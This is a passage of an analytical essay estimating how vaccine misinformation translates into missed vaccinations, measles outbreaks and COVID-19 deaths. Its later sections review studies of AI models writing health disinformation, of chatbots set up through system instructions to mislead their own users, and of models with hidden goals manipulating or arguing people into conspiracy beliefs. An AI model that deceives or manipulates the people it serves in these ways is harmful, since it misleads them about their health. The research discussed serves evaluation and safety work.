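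The revised formula seems to have a different problem, which makes the estimate too low. It counts only the vaccinations lost on the day after exposure, although people in the model who become unwilling stay unwilling. Suppose tweets turn 1,000 people against the vaccine in a place where 0.5% of willing people get vaccinated each day. The formula counts only the five vaccinations lost the next day. If they had stayed willing, about 610 of them would have been vaccinated over the following 190 days.

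The researchers also simulated the same months with exposure set to zero and compared the results with the real records, which gave a second estimate of 980,000 lost vaccinations. In 2024, this seemed to confirm the figure of 750,000. The August 2025 revision repeats the 980,000 and calls it compatible with the new estimate of 14,086, although it is about 70 times larger. The days missing from the formula could account for this gap.

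The 980,000 estimate comes from comparing a simulation with real records, so any error in the model's fit to those records becomes part of the estimated effect. The number is also identical in both preprints even though γₑ changed, so the researchers may not have rerun the simulation. They prefer the smaller estimate because they consider its method better at dealing with confounding.

The lower end of the first credible interval is 34 times the upper end of the second, yet each interval extends less than 25% either side of its estimate. The intervals can be this narrow and this far apart because they cover uncertainty about the parameters but assume that the model and the formula are right, and the main uncertainty was in the formula.

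An analyst who accepts the causal claim should therefore use a range of about 14,000 to 1 million refusals, or 0.004% to 0.3% of the US population. The top of the range is about a third of the 3 million missed vaccinations that Allen's team estimated for Facebook. An analyst who doubts the causal claim should extend the range down to zero.

### What happened when Facebook removed anti-vaccine content

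Researchers can also study what happens when a platform removes posts. In December 2020 Facebook announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and in February 2021 it extended the policy to all vaccines. Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, followed 114 anti-vaccine pages and 92 anti-vaccine groups until February 2022. They projected the previous year's trends forward and compared the projections with what happened, and did the same for pro-vaccine pages and groups.

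Facebook removed a lot of material. By the end, 37 of the anti-vaccine pages and 28 of the groups were gone. The number of posts on pages fell to about half the projection. In groups, it was 68% below the projection, compared with 63% in an earlier version of the paper.

Engagement (likes, comments, shares and other reactions) did not clearly fall. On anti-vaccine pages it was 27% below the projection, but the 95% range runs from 72% below to 90% above. In anti-vaccine groups it was 33% above the projection, although this did not differ significantly from the change in pro-vaccine groups.

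Broniatowski and colleagues think people who wanted this content looked for it elsewhere. Links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab, which had looser rules, became about three times as common. Their simulation of Facebook matched the real data best when they assumed that removals sent people to the remaining pages and groups.

These results are harder to interpret because Americans began receiving COVID-19 vaccines within weeks of the new policy, so interest in vaccines would have surged anyway. A projection from the previous year could not account for that surge. Engagement might have risen much further if Facebook had done nothing. The pro-vaccine comparison should help with this problem, but it included only eight groups.

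Engagement also doesn't measure how many people saw the posts, and the researchers had no vaccination records for the people involved. A more direct test would compare vaccination rates in areas where many residents belonged to the deleted groups with rates in similar areas where few did.

Still, the number of posts fell by half or more without a matching fall in engagement, so post counts are a poor guide to audience size. This is another reason to doubt the exposure measure that Bollenbacher and colleagues used, which assumes that twice as many tweets means twice as much exposure. The finding may also mean that adding posts to a platform increases their total audience less than proportionally.

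### A checklist for judging such studies

Anyone who wants to use one of these studies in an estimate of harm can check five things.

| Check | What a good study does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure measure | Records what people saw | It counts posts or shares, or gives small places high scores automatically |
| Confounders | Adjusts for politics, income, rurality, access to vaccines and earlier vaccination | The association disappears when another team adds some of these |
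| Reverse causation | Measures exposure before attitudes changed | The exposure figure includes people's later behaviour |
| Placebo test | Uses a false date, or posts on an unrelated subject, in the same places | The test would give the same result if a local confounder were responsible |
| Sensitivity to model choices | Repeats the estimate with other reasonable methods and reports the full spread | Two methods disagree by far more than the stated interval |

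## Converting missed vaccinations into outbreaks and deaths

A missed vaccination causes harm only if the infection reaches the unvaccinated person, and the chance of that depends on the disease and on how many people nearby are immune. The number of deaths per missed vaccination therefore varies by disease and place.

### When an outbreak can grow

The reproduction number is the average number of people one infected person infects. Epidemiologists write R0 for its value in a population where nobody is immune. Textbooks usually put it between 12 and 18 for measles. Immunity lowers the number in proportion, so if R0 is 12 and three-quarters of a patient's contacts are immune, the patient infects three people instead of twelve. An outbreak can grow only while each case infects more than one other person. It therefore shrinks once the immune share of the population passes the herd immunity threshold:

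herd immunity threshold = 1 − 1/R0

With an R0 of 12, the threshold is 1 − 1/12, or 91.7%. Uptake has to be higher than that because the vaccine does not work for everyone. Parkinson (2026), in *Measles Update*, gives an estimate by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that two doses are 97% effective. About 94.5% of people would then need both doses. The number of people each case infects is:

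R0 × (1 − uptake × effectiveness)

At 95% uptake, each case infects an average of 12 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.97), or about 0.94, other people, so outbreaks die out. At 93% uptake, the average rises to about 1.2, so outbreaks can grow.

In a town of 100,000, that two-point fall means 2,000 more unvaccinated people. At 95% uptake, one imported case leads to about 17 cases on average, counting the first. At 93%, an outbreak that took hold would infect about 2,800 people if everyone mixed evenly and nobody intervened. That is more than one case per additional missed vaccination, because the outbreak also infects people who were already unvaccinated and people whose vaccine had failed. A fall from 99% to 97% would only raise the average from about two cases per imported case to between three and four.

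The result is sensitive to R0. If R0 were 18 instead of 12, stopping measles would require 97.4% uptake, and even at 95% uptake each case would infect 1.4 others on average.

### Why clusters matter more than the average

The calculation above assumes that unvaccinated people are spread evenly, but they often live near each other, attend the same schools or belong to the same church. Suppose the town's average uptake is still 95%, but 4,000 of its residents belong to a close-knit community in which only half are vaccinated. If that community rarely mixes with the rest of the town, the invented figures are as follows.

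| | People | Uptake | People each case infects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-knit community | 4,000 | 50% | 6.2 |
| Everyone else | 96,000 | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| Whole town, if evenly mixed | 100,000 | 95% | 0.94 |

A single case in the close-knit community could infect nearly all of the roughly 2,060 people there who are not immune, even though the town looks safe on average. The rest of the town would see only a few cases. For this reason the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the regional office of the World Health Organization, asks for 95% coverage "in every community" (Xinhua, *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status*, 2026), not just as a national average.

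The effect of a false claim also depends on where its audience lives. If it deters another 100 people in the close-knit community, the next outbreak there will have about 97 more cases, whereas deterring 100 people in the rest of the town will add an average of about 0.2 cases for each imported case. The greatest damage per missed vaccination comes in places near the threshold, where a small fall in uptake makes a large outbreak possible. A national estimate of missed vaccinations does not show which of these places they were in.

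### COVID-19 deaths at one common rate

COVID-19 was spreading almost everywhere in the United States in 2021, so an unvaccinated person's own risk of dying is a reasonable starting point. *Effects of antivaccine tweets on COVID-19 vaccinations, cases, and deaths* puts that risk at 57 deaths per 100,000 unvaccinated people from February to August 2021, and estimates that vaccination would have prevented 94% of them. That comes to 54 preventable deaths per 100,000 missed vaccinations, or about one in 1,900. (The paper's appendix ends by giving 8 deaths per 100,000, but 8 is the total for all 14,086 people who refused vaccination. Using it as a rate would understate deaths sevenfold.)

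Applying the same rate to the Facebook and Twitter estimates makes them comparable.

| Source of the estimate | Missed vaccinations | Deaths, February to August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All vaccine-sceptical links on Facebook | 3 million | 1,600 |
| Flagged links on Facebook (one forty-sixth) | 65,000 | 35 |
| Anti-vaccine tweets, published estimate | 14,000 | 8 |
| Anti-vaccine tweets, alternative simulation | 980,000 | 525 |

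The death estimates differ by the same factors as the estimates of missed vaccinations, so all the uncertainty in the vaccination estimates carries over to them. The conversion also adds several errors.

The later waves are the largest omission that is easy to measure. *Estimated preventable COVID-19-associated deaths due to non-vaccination in the United States* (Jia, Hanage and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 232,000 unvaccinated adults who died between 30 May 2021 and 3 September 2022 would have lived if vaccinated. Of these, 144,000 tested positive by early December 2021 and 76,300 in the following five months, which included the first Omicron wave. If an average of about 50 million adults were unvaccinated over the whole period (a round number for illustration), the rate is 464 per 100,000, almost nine times the common rate. At that rate, three million people who stayed unvaccinated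 throughout would account for about 13,900 deaths instead of 1,600. People who only delayed their first dose until the autumn of 2021 would have avoided much of that risk.

Neither rate includes onward infections. An unvaccinated person who catches the virus may pass it to a grandparent, whose death does not appear in the table. If each case leads to 0.9 others on average, 100 initial cases grow to 1,000 in total before the chain dies out. Estimating onward infections properly takes a model of transmission. *The impact of COVID-19 vaccination in the US* (Yamana, Galanti and colleagues, 2023) used a county-by-county model to estimate that vaccination was associated with over 8 million fewer confirmed cases in its first six months. Including transmission would not simply multiply the deaths, because some people whom vaccination protects in one wave catch the virus in the next.

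The estimate could be too high or too low, depending on the ages of the people deterred. People aged 65 and over accounted for 59% of the preventable deaths in Jia's estimate, and people under 30 for just over 1%. If alarming headlines mainly deterred people in their twenties, even an estimate of 1,600 deaths would be far too high. The common rate also includes deaths in February and March 2021, when many Americans could not yet get a vaccine. Someone who saw a false claim in February and would otherwise have had a first dose in May faced no extra risk before May.

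### A simulation with misinformed groups

DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the amplification of epidemic spread by individuals exposed to misinformation*, tried to include onward infections. They located about 2 million Twitter users across the US and kept those in the 341 counties with more than 200 users each. They counted anyone who had shared a link to a low-credibility website as misinformed. Other users became misinformed if they had retweeted enough misinformed people, with the threshold set at one person in the worst case and 20 in the best. The researchers then used this sample to populate a simulated network of about 20 million people, with contacts based on mobile phone movements, and simulated a virus spreading through it.

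In the worst case, an additional 14% of the population caught the disease during the epidemic, a relative increase of 32% over the best case. DeVerna and colleagues calculate that 14% of the US population would be nearly 47 million people. The peak was also six times higher than in the best case and came about two weeks earlier.

These results depend on assumptions that the simulation did not test. The researchers assumed that misinformation makes people behave less carefully, and that a single misinformed contact can be enough to cause this. But in the experiments on vaccination intentions, one exposure to a typical false claim changed the intentions of at most about two people in 100. The researchers also set the probability of transmission at 1 for misinformed people, 100 times the 0.01 they set for everyone else. The Council of Canadian Academies' expert panel report *Fault Lines* (2023)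 cites Canadian data from the summer of 2021 in which unvaccinated people were only 12 times as likely as vaccinated people to catch COVID-19. Misinformed people in the simulation also refuse masks and distancing, but many real people who share a dubious link still get vaccinated or stay at home when they are ill.

The simulation covers a single wave, and DeVerna and colleagues describe their transmission values as "somewhat arbitrary". They reasonably present the 14% as a bound on the possible harm, and it should not be used as a measurement in an estimate of deaths. It is also not the difference between a world with misinformation and one without, because even the best case includes everyone who shared the links.

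The simulation does show how risk spreads between groups once one group behaves less carefully. In a simpler version of the model, the misinformed group also raised infections among people who followed health advice. When misinformed people mixed mostly with each other, everyone else was better protected but infections rose among the misinformed, much as in the town with the close-knit community.

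### The US measles outbreaks of 2025 and 2026

The recent return of measles to the United States is a useful test of whether anyone can attribute an outbreak to misinformation. The country had 2,289 confirmed cases in 2025. It had already had 5,412 in 2026 by 12 November, according to Contagion Live's *It's Official* (2026). On 17 November PAHO withdrew the measles elimination status that the US had held since 2000, because the same strain had circulated for at least 12 months. (In a KFF explainer, Michaud (2026), in *Measles Elimination Status*, gives 5,412 as the count since January 2025, but it covers 2026 alone.)

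By 3 December 2026, the US had 6,943 confirmed measles cases, the most in any year since 1991. Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026) cites CDC figures of 775 people hospitalized and 12 deaths, while Parkinson reports that state health departments count at least 15 deaths. The CDC's death count equals 1.7 deaths per 1,000 confirmed cases.

About 97% of the patients were unvaccinated or had unknown vaccination status. This is strong evidence that missed vaccinations allowed the outbreaks to grow, but it doesn't show why people missed them. Some of the patients with unknown status may also have been vaccinated and lost the record.

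Parkinson reports that the share of kindergarten children with their MMR doses fell 2.8 points, from 95.2% in the school year that began in 2019 to 92.4% in the one that began in 2025. Misinformation is a plausible cause, because the natural experiments found that vaccine scares can lower US uptake by one to four points. But the fall happened over six years that included a pandemic, so it has other possible explanations. In the evenly mixed model, the fall would raise the number of people each case infects from 0.9 to 1.2, but kindergarten children are only one year group.

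One of these is access, because children who started kindergarten in 2025 were mostly due their first dose in late 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic had disrupted routine appointments. Some parents may have fallen behind without doubting the vaccine. Exemption laws also matter. States require MMR for school, but most let parents refuse it for non-medical reasons. A parent with mild doubts is more likely to skip the vaccine where an exemption takes one signature than where it takes a doctor's appointment. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing children whose parents requested exemptions with those who were behind schedule, and by checking whether uptake fell further in states that had made exemptions easier to get.

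Official statements came too late to explain most of the fall in vaccination. Healthbeat's *As U.S. is poised to lose measles-free status* (2026) and HealthDay's *Top CDC official says measles surge is the cost of doing business* (2026) both report that the CDC's new deputy head played down the loss of elimination status in January 2026, when the outbreaks had been going on for a year. Such remarks could still discourage parents who are deciding now, although Contagion Live notes that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the CDC's director continue to recommend MMR. Kennedy had questioned vaccines for years before taking office, so official statements and vaccine-sceptical content are not fully separate causes.

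The federal response may have affected how far measles spread. KFF Health News investigations, cited by HealthDay, found that the Trump administration impeded help to West Texas, although the CDC later sent vaccines and testing support. A slow response makes an outbreak larger regardless of why people were unvaccinated.

There is better evidence for long-standing refusal in particular communities. CDC's *Ongoing Measles Transmission in the United States* (2026) describes a large outbreak that began in April 2026, spread to 24 states and was "largely among a closeknit community". Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which both had large outbreaks, account for 13 of the 15 deaths in the states' count. HealthDay's *New measles spread across states threatens US elimination status* reports that Canada lost its elimination status in 2025 after an outbreak that started at a Mennonite gathering. Low vaccine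 uptake in such communities can long predate social media. False claims may still contribute to it, but so may religion, distance from doctors or distrust of government.

The patients' ages also suggest that recent online claims were not the main cause. People aged 20 and over made up 42% of the cases in 2026, up from 29% in 2025. They were due their first dose by about 2007, when few parents used social media. But the autism scare may have deterred some of their parents, and later claims may have deterred some of the patients from catching up on missed doses as adults.

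Infections from abroad started at least some of the outbreaks. CIDRAP's *US ‘highly likely’ to lose measles elimination status this fall, analysis warns* (2026) traces the epidemic to two imported cases in Texas in early 2025. Only 19 of the 6,943 cases in 2026 were in international visitors, but one case can start an outbreak. Travellers had brought measles into the US for decades, and Healthbeat explains that high vaccination rates usually stopped it from spreading. More infections may also have been arriving, since 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026) reports 58,213 cases across the Americas.

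The shares of cases due to each of these causes do not add up to 100%. Suppose a mother believes a false claim, lives in a state with an easy exemption, and leaves her child unvaccinated, and the child is infected. She would have vaccinated the child if she had never heard the claim or if the law had been stricter. Either change would have prevented the infection, so each cause is responsible for the whole case. An estimate of misinformation's share therefore has to specify what would have happened without it if everything else had stayed the same.

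The invented town shows how much the share of cases attributable to misinformation can vary. Suppose misinformation lowered uptake in the close-knit community by four points, about as much as American television coverage did in 2007 among the most receptive parents. Without it, uptake would have been 54% instead of 50%, each case would still have infected 5.7 others, and the outbreak would have had about 1,900 cases instead of 2,060. Misinformation would account for 8% of the cases. In the evenly mixed town, a fall of only two points accounts for nearly all the cases. The CDC's description of the multistate outbreak suggests that much of the recent spread was more like that in the close-knit community.

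Public data on the outbreaks therefore do not support an estimate of misinformation's share, and attributing all 6,943 cases to it would seriously overstate its effect. Researchers could make a better estimate by interviewing the families of unvaccinated patients and of vaccinated people in the same neighbourhoods. They would need to ask when each family decided, what it had heard by then and whether it had tried to get an appointment. Families may misremember their reasons, but even the dates would help rule out claims as causes if they appeared after the decision.

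### What published totals assign to misinformation

Jia and colleagues estimated that being unvaccinated, for whatever reason, led to 232,000 deaths. For each age group and week, they multiplied the number of unvaccinated adults by the difference in death rates between unvaccinated and vaccinated people. They used records from 30 jurisdictions with 68% of the US population and extended the result to the whole country. Vaccinated people may have been healthier or more cautious, which would make the vaccine appear to prevent more deaths than it did. But the estimate leaves out deaths among people whom the unvaccinated infected.

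The paper never mentions misinformation, but other writers quote its death total next to claims about misinformation. For example, *The role and influence of perceived experts in an anti-vaccine misinformation community* (Harris, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2023) gives the 232,000 deaths and says in the next sentence that misinformation may reduce uptake. Both statements are accurate, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that misinformation caused the deaths. If Facebook's vaccine-sceptical links caused 3 million of about 50 million adults to stay unvaccinated, they would account for 6% of the deaths, which is where the figure of 13,900 comes from. Flagged links alone would account for about 0.1%, or 300 deaths.

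The Council of Canadian Academies attributes a share of the harm to misinformation. Its panel simulated the pandemic in Canada from March to November 2021, with about 7,900 deaths in the model, and then repeated the simulation with fewer people hesitant about vaccination. It based the reductions on a survey of the 14% of adults who were hesitant, half of them reluctant and half refusing outright. Among the reluctant, 34% agreed that COVID-19 was a hoax or exaggerated, as did 73% of those who refused. Larger shares, 66% of the reluctant and 85% of those who refused, agreed that vaccines cause many problems that are covered up.

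| Scenario | More people vaccinated | Fewer deaths | Share of the deaths that full acceptance prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody believes COVID-19 is a hoax or exaggerated | 2.35 million | 2,800 | 93% |
| Nobody believes vaccine harms are covered up | 3.23 million | 2,900 | 97% |
| Everyone accepts vaccination | 4.33 million | 3,000 | 100% |

The panel therefore attributes nearly all the avoidable deaths to misinformation, assuming that everyone who believed the disease was exaggerated would otherwise have accepted a vaccine. But reverse causation is possible here too. Someone who refuses a vaccine out of fear of needles may then agree that the disease is exaggerated, and the survey cannot show which came first because it recorded the belief and the refusal together. Whether the disease is exaggerated is also partly a matter of opinion, and a person can conclude that it is without seeing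 any false claim.

Another survey that the panel cites gives a reason to doubt the assumption. It found that 16% of Canadians thought the severity of the pandemic was exaggerated. In the survey behind the model, only about 7.5% of adults were both vaccine-hesitant and thought COVID-19 was a hoax or exaggerated. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it suggests that perhaps half the people with this belief were willing to be vaccinated anyway.

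The 93% is also surprising given the model's own vaccination figures. Removing the hoax belief adds only 54% as many vaccinations as full acceptance does, yet it prevents almost as many deaths. The panel explains that earlier vaccination protected older people before the autumn wave. That helps explain why a modest rise in uptake saved so many lives, but not why vaccinating another 2 million people would save only about 200 more.

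The panel found that its results stayed within roughly 10% when it varied the model's inputs, but this does not test the assumption about beliefs. The panel calls the estimate conservative because the model holds the weekly risk of infection constant for vaccinated and unvaccinated people, so extra vaccinations in the model protect only the people who receive them. This is a good reason to think the estimated number of deaths from non-vaccination is too low, but it does not show that misinformation's estimated share of those deaths is also too low.

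The full report says that misinformation "contributed to" hesitancy. A one-page summary by the Council of Canadian Academies lists the 2,800 deaths under the heading "costs of COVID-19 misinformation", and DeVerna and colleagues write that misinformation caused them. An analyst can keep the simulation but change the assumption that everyone who believed the hoax claim would otherwise have accepted a vaccine. If half would have, the 2,800 deaths fall to about 1,400, and if a tenth would have, they fall to about 280.

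## Testing how well AI models write and argue for false health claims

The estimates so far concern claims that people wrote. To judge what an AI model could contribute, researchers can test whether the model will write a false health claim on request, whether the result convinces people, and whether those people then act differently. Reports of such tests often fail to separate these questions. *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models* (Menz, Kuderer and colleagues, 2024) measured only whether chatbots would write disinformation, but it introduced the results with an estimate that the United States could have avoided more than 200,000 COVID-19 deaths if people had followed public health recommendations. That estimate, which is close to Jia's count of deaths from non-vaccination, was not based on AI-written text.

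Two of the three answers affect factors that are multiplied to estimate deaths. How convincing the text is affects the fall in intention per person exposed, and whether people act on it affects the share of that fall that becomes behaviour. The model's willingness to write the text is not one of the factors, and a refusal prevents harm only if it keeps a false claim from people who would otherwise have seen it.

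### Whether models comply

In September 2023, Menz and colleagues sent five chatbots 40 direct requests each for blog posts claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. ChatGPT, Google's Bard and HuggingChat (running Meta's Llama 2) wrote 113 of the 120 posts requested from them. Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude 2 refused every direct request, and each also refused another 80 less direct ones. ChatGPT and Copilot both ran OpenAI's GPT-4, so their opposite results came from how each company had set up its product. Twelve weeks later, Copilot was also producing disinformation.

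Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, tested a different threat model, in which someone sets up a health chatbot to mislead its users. They asked each of five models ten health questions twice, and 88 of the 100 answers were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave false answers every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20 cases. Here the person typing the question is the victim, so a safeguard that checks only for suspicious questions would miss the attack.

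All of those models are now old. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) is a later audit of six consumer chatbots, covering November 2025. The researchers sent each chatbot 90 requests about six false claims, including that vaccines cause autism.

| Chatbot | Model | Disinformation from 30 direct requests | Disinformation from 60 indirect requests |
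|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0 | 58 |
| Copilot | GPT-5 | 14 | 46 |
| Grok | Grok 4 | 19 | 35 |
| Meta AI | Llama 4 | 14 | 52 |

Gemini would have looked as safe as ChatGPT and Claude in a test that used only direct requests. Copilot refused all the direct requests in September 2023 but later complied with almost half, so safeguards can get worse as companies update their products. *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards* reports similar differences between image generators, with Reve producing harmful health content for 98% of requests and ChatGPT 4o for none.

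If 90 independent requests for false health articles all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, someone who tried 20 times would have a 46% chance of getting at least one article, which may be all they need. They could also switch to another model. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* found that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote nearly all the medical disinformation that researchers requested. A refusal by one developer's model therefore reduces harm only to the extent that the alternatives are worse or harder to use.

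These audits also leave out most of what lowered vaccination intentions on Facebook. Modi and colleagues counted an answer as disinformation only if it presented a false claim as fact, without a correction or disclaimer. The *Chicago Tribune* headline about the "healthy" doctor, the most viewed of the unflagged links, would not have counted. A developer could test for this by asking a model for articles that discourage vaccination using only accurate facts, but would then have to decide which of those articles a responsible model should refuse to write.

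### Scoring the text without readers

Some tests also score how manipulative the text is. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked three models to write propaganda articles on 1,000 subjects taken from the news. They then ran the articles through software they had trained to recognise propaganda and some of its techniques, such as name-calling and appeals to fear. The software classified 99% of the articles by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those by Llama 3.1.

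Three experts who read a sample of the Llama articles mostly agreed with the software's ratings, so the software seems to detect propaganda. But nobody measured whether the articles changed readers' minds. An article full of name-calling might put off the undecided readers a campaigner most wants to reach.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a much larger test with human participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The experiments used Gemini 3 Pro and covered public policy, finance and health.

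About a third of the participants talked to a model with a hidden goal, such as promoting one of two products, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. The researchers call this explicit steering. Another third talked to a model with the same kind of goal but no instructions to manipulate. This model was also told not to deceive anyone or make things up. The rest read information cards that favoured one side. Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges.

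In the health task, 3,189 people chose a problem (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and read about two fictitious supplements for it. One worked better but had more, or less certain, side effects. For example, one sleep tablet worked within 20 minutes but left 30% of users groggy the next morning, while the other took over an hour and had few side effects. Participants rated their preference from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation or the six cards, which contained invented customer reviews, three praising the promoted supplement and three criticising the other.

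Participants could then give up some or all of their bonus payment for a trial of the supplement and say whether they wanted to consult a health adviser about it. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

| Outcome in the health task | Explicit steering | Steering without manipulative instructions | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted supplement, among people who had preferred the other | 55% | 41% | 46% |
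| Moved at least halfway to full support, among people already neutral or in favour | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Agreed to consult an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Gave up bonus money for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Explicit steering reversed significantly more preferences than the cards did. With explicit steering, 271 people switched and 221 did not, compared with 234 and 271 for the cards. The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 1.42. The share of people who switched was about a fifth higher (55% against 46%), not 42% higher, because the ratio compares odds. Without manipulative instructions, the model strengthened existing preferences significantly less often than the cards did. Neither form of steering made a significant difference to either behaviour.

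The behavioural results offer limited reassurance. For explicit steering, the 95% range for the difference in the share of people giving up bonus money runs from a fall of about 1.3 percentage points to a rise of about 3.9. That range easily includes a true effect of two points, as large as the fall in intention in the invented example at the start. Also, the paper describes both health measures as concerning the supplement the participant had chosen. If the analysis counted either supplement, a model could have switched many people from one to the other without changing the total.

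The comparison with cards also needs care, because 46% of the people who had preferred the other supplement changed sides after reading the cards' six short reviews. No group rated the supplements twice without seeing anything in between, so the experiment can't separate persuasion from people changing their minds on their own about products they had just heard of. The comparison is still useful for measuring what AI adds, since a campaigner without a chatbot could write fake reviews.

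Gemini was more effective in the other two subjects. In finance, 49% of people in the explicit steering group moved much further towards an investment they already favoured, compared with 17% of those who read cards. They were also more likely to invest their bonus (62% against 52%). The health chatbot may have been less capable than the other two. Participants given the model without manipulative instructions rated its knowledge at 2.78 out of 5 in health, compared with 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in public policy, and found it more repetitive in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's health safeguards may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. If so, the weak result in health reflects that model's safeguards more than people's resistance to false health claims.

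### Arguing people into conspiracy beliefs

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested real beliefs rather than a choice between two invented products, as in the supplement task. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and the participants rated their confidence again. Fact-checking software classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

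| Model and instructions | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
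| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

On average, the models were about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them, but very large changes toward the truth were more common than very large changes away from it. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory when instructed to argue for it. It complied in only 21% of these conversations, so average belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97% of conversations, although an earlier Claude model had refused all 90 requests in the November 2025 audit. The models, subjects and instructions all differed, so both rates can be right. But a developer can't assume that a model which refuses to write false health articles will also refuse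 to argue for a false belief in conversation.

Telling GPT-4o to argue accurately cut its effect by nearly two-thirds, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. When it argued for the theory, it still achieved 64% of the standard model's effect, mostly by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. The instruction also protects people only when the chatbot's operator wants it to be accurate, and someone spreading disinformation would leave it out.

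Participants then had a second conversation, in which they learned that the AI had misled them and its false claims were corrected. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is good evidence that the beliefs were not yet firmly held, but weaker evidence about corrections outside the laboratory, where people rarely get a personal rebuttal minutes after hearing a false claim. Because participants were corrected immediately, as in Greene and Murphy's follow-up, the study also can't show how long an uncorrected belief would last.

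In the fourth experiment, people wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Among those who heard arguments against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. Among those who heard arguments in favour, it rose by no more than nine points with any model, and none of those rises was statistically significant. If people behave the same way with real posts, those convinced by a chatbot may expose few others to the theory.

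None of these changes can go directly into the estimate of deaths, because they are average shifts in belief, not falls in the share of people who intend to vaccinate. Costello and colleagues also deliberately recruited people who were unsure and so had the most room to move in either direction.

### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested which features of a model matter most for persuasion. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and measured their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale.

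The most effective strategy was to provide facts and evidence. A model told to do this moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals were less effective than that basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

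Training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would persuade, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded that of a version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download a model that small and run it without a company's safeguards, so developers can reduce only part of the risk by controlling their own chatbots. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

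Conversations with a model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message by the same model, which implies an effect of roughly 10 points compared with 7. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Experiments on human-written misinformation rarely measure how long effects last, so this result fills a gap, but shifts in political opinion may fade at a different rate from fears about a vaccine.

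Later experiments support the importance of information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since received coaching disappeared. Because the restriction covered both, the result doesn't show which mattered more. Either way, much of the AI's advantage depends on someone reading long replies, which makes it a poor fit for short social media posts.

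### Why counting tactics does not predict success

Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often Gemini used eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency, but only in the public policy conversations. With explicit steering, 30.3% of replies contained at least one tactic, compared with 8.8% without manipulative instructions. Yet the two versions reversed about 49% and 46% of opinions, which was not a significant difference. The cards reversed 31%.

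This makes sense if people are persuaded mostly by facts and arguments, as Hackenburg's results suggest. Both versions could supply plenty of them, and an obvious attempt to frighten people may make them suspicious. Within individual conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while attacking an opposing group or casting doubt on other sources of information was associated with more.

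Those correlations could mislead, however, because Gemini may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. The count of tactics is also noisy. The researchers used another AI model to label the tactics, and its labels matched those of human judges only 57% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult replies, although it did well on clear examples. This noise can't easily explain the main result, because the difference in tactics between the two versions was so large.

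Counting false claims works little better. In the conspiracy experiments, 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's claims were false, compared with 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's, but Claude raised belief more.

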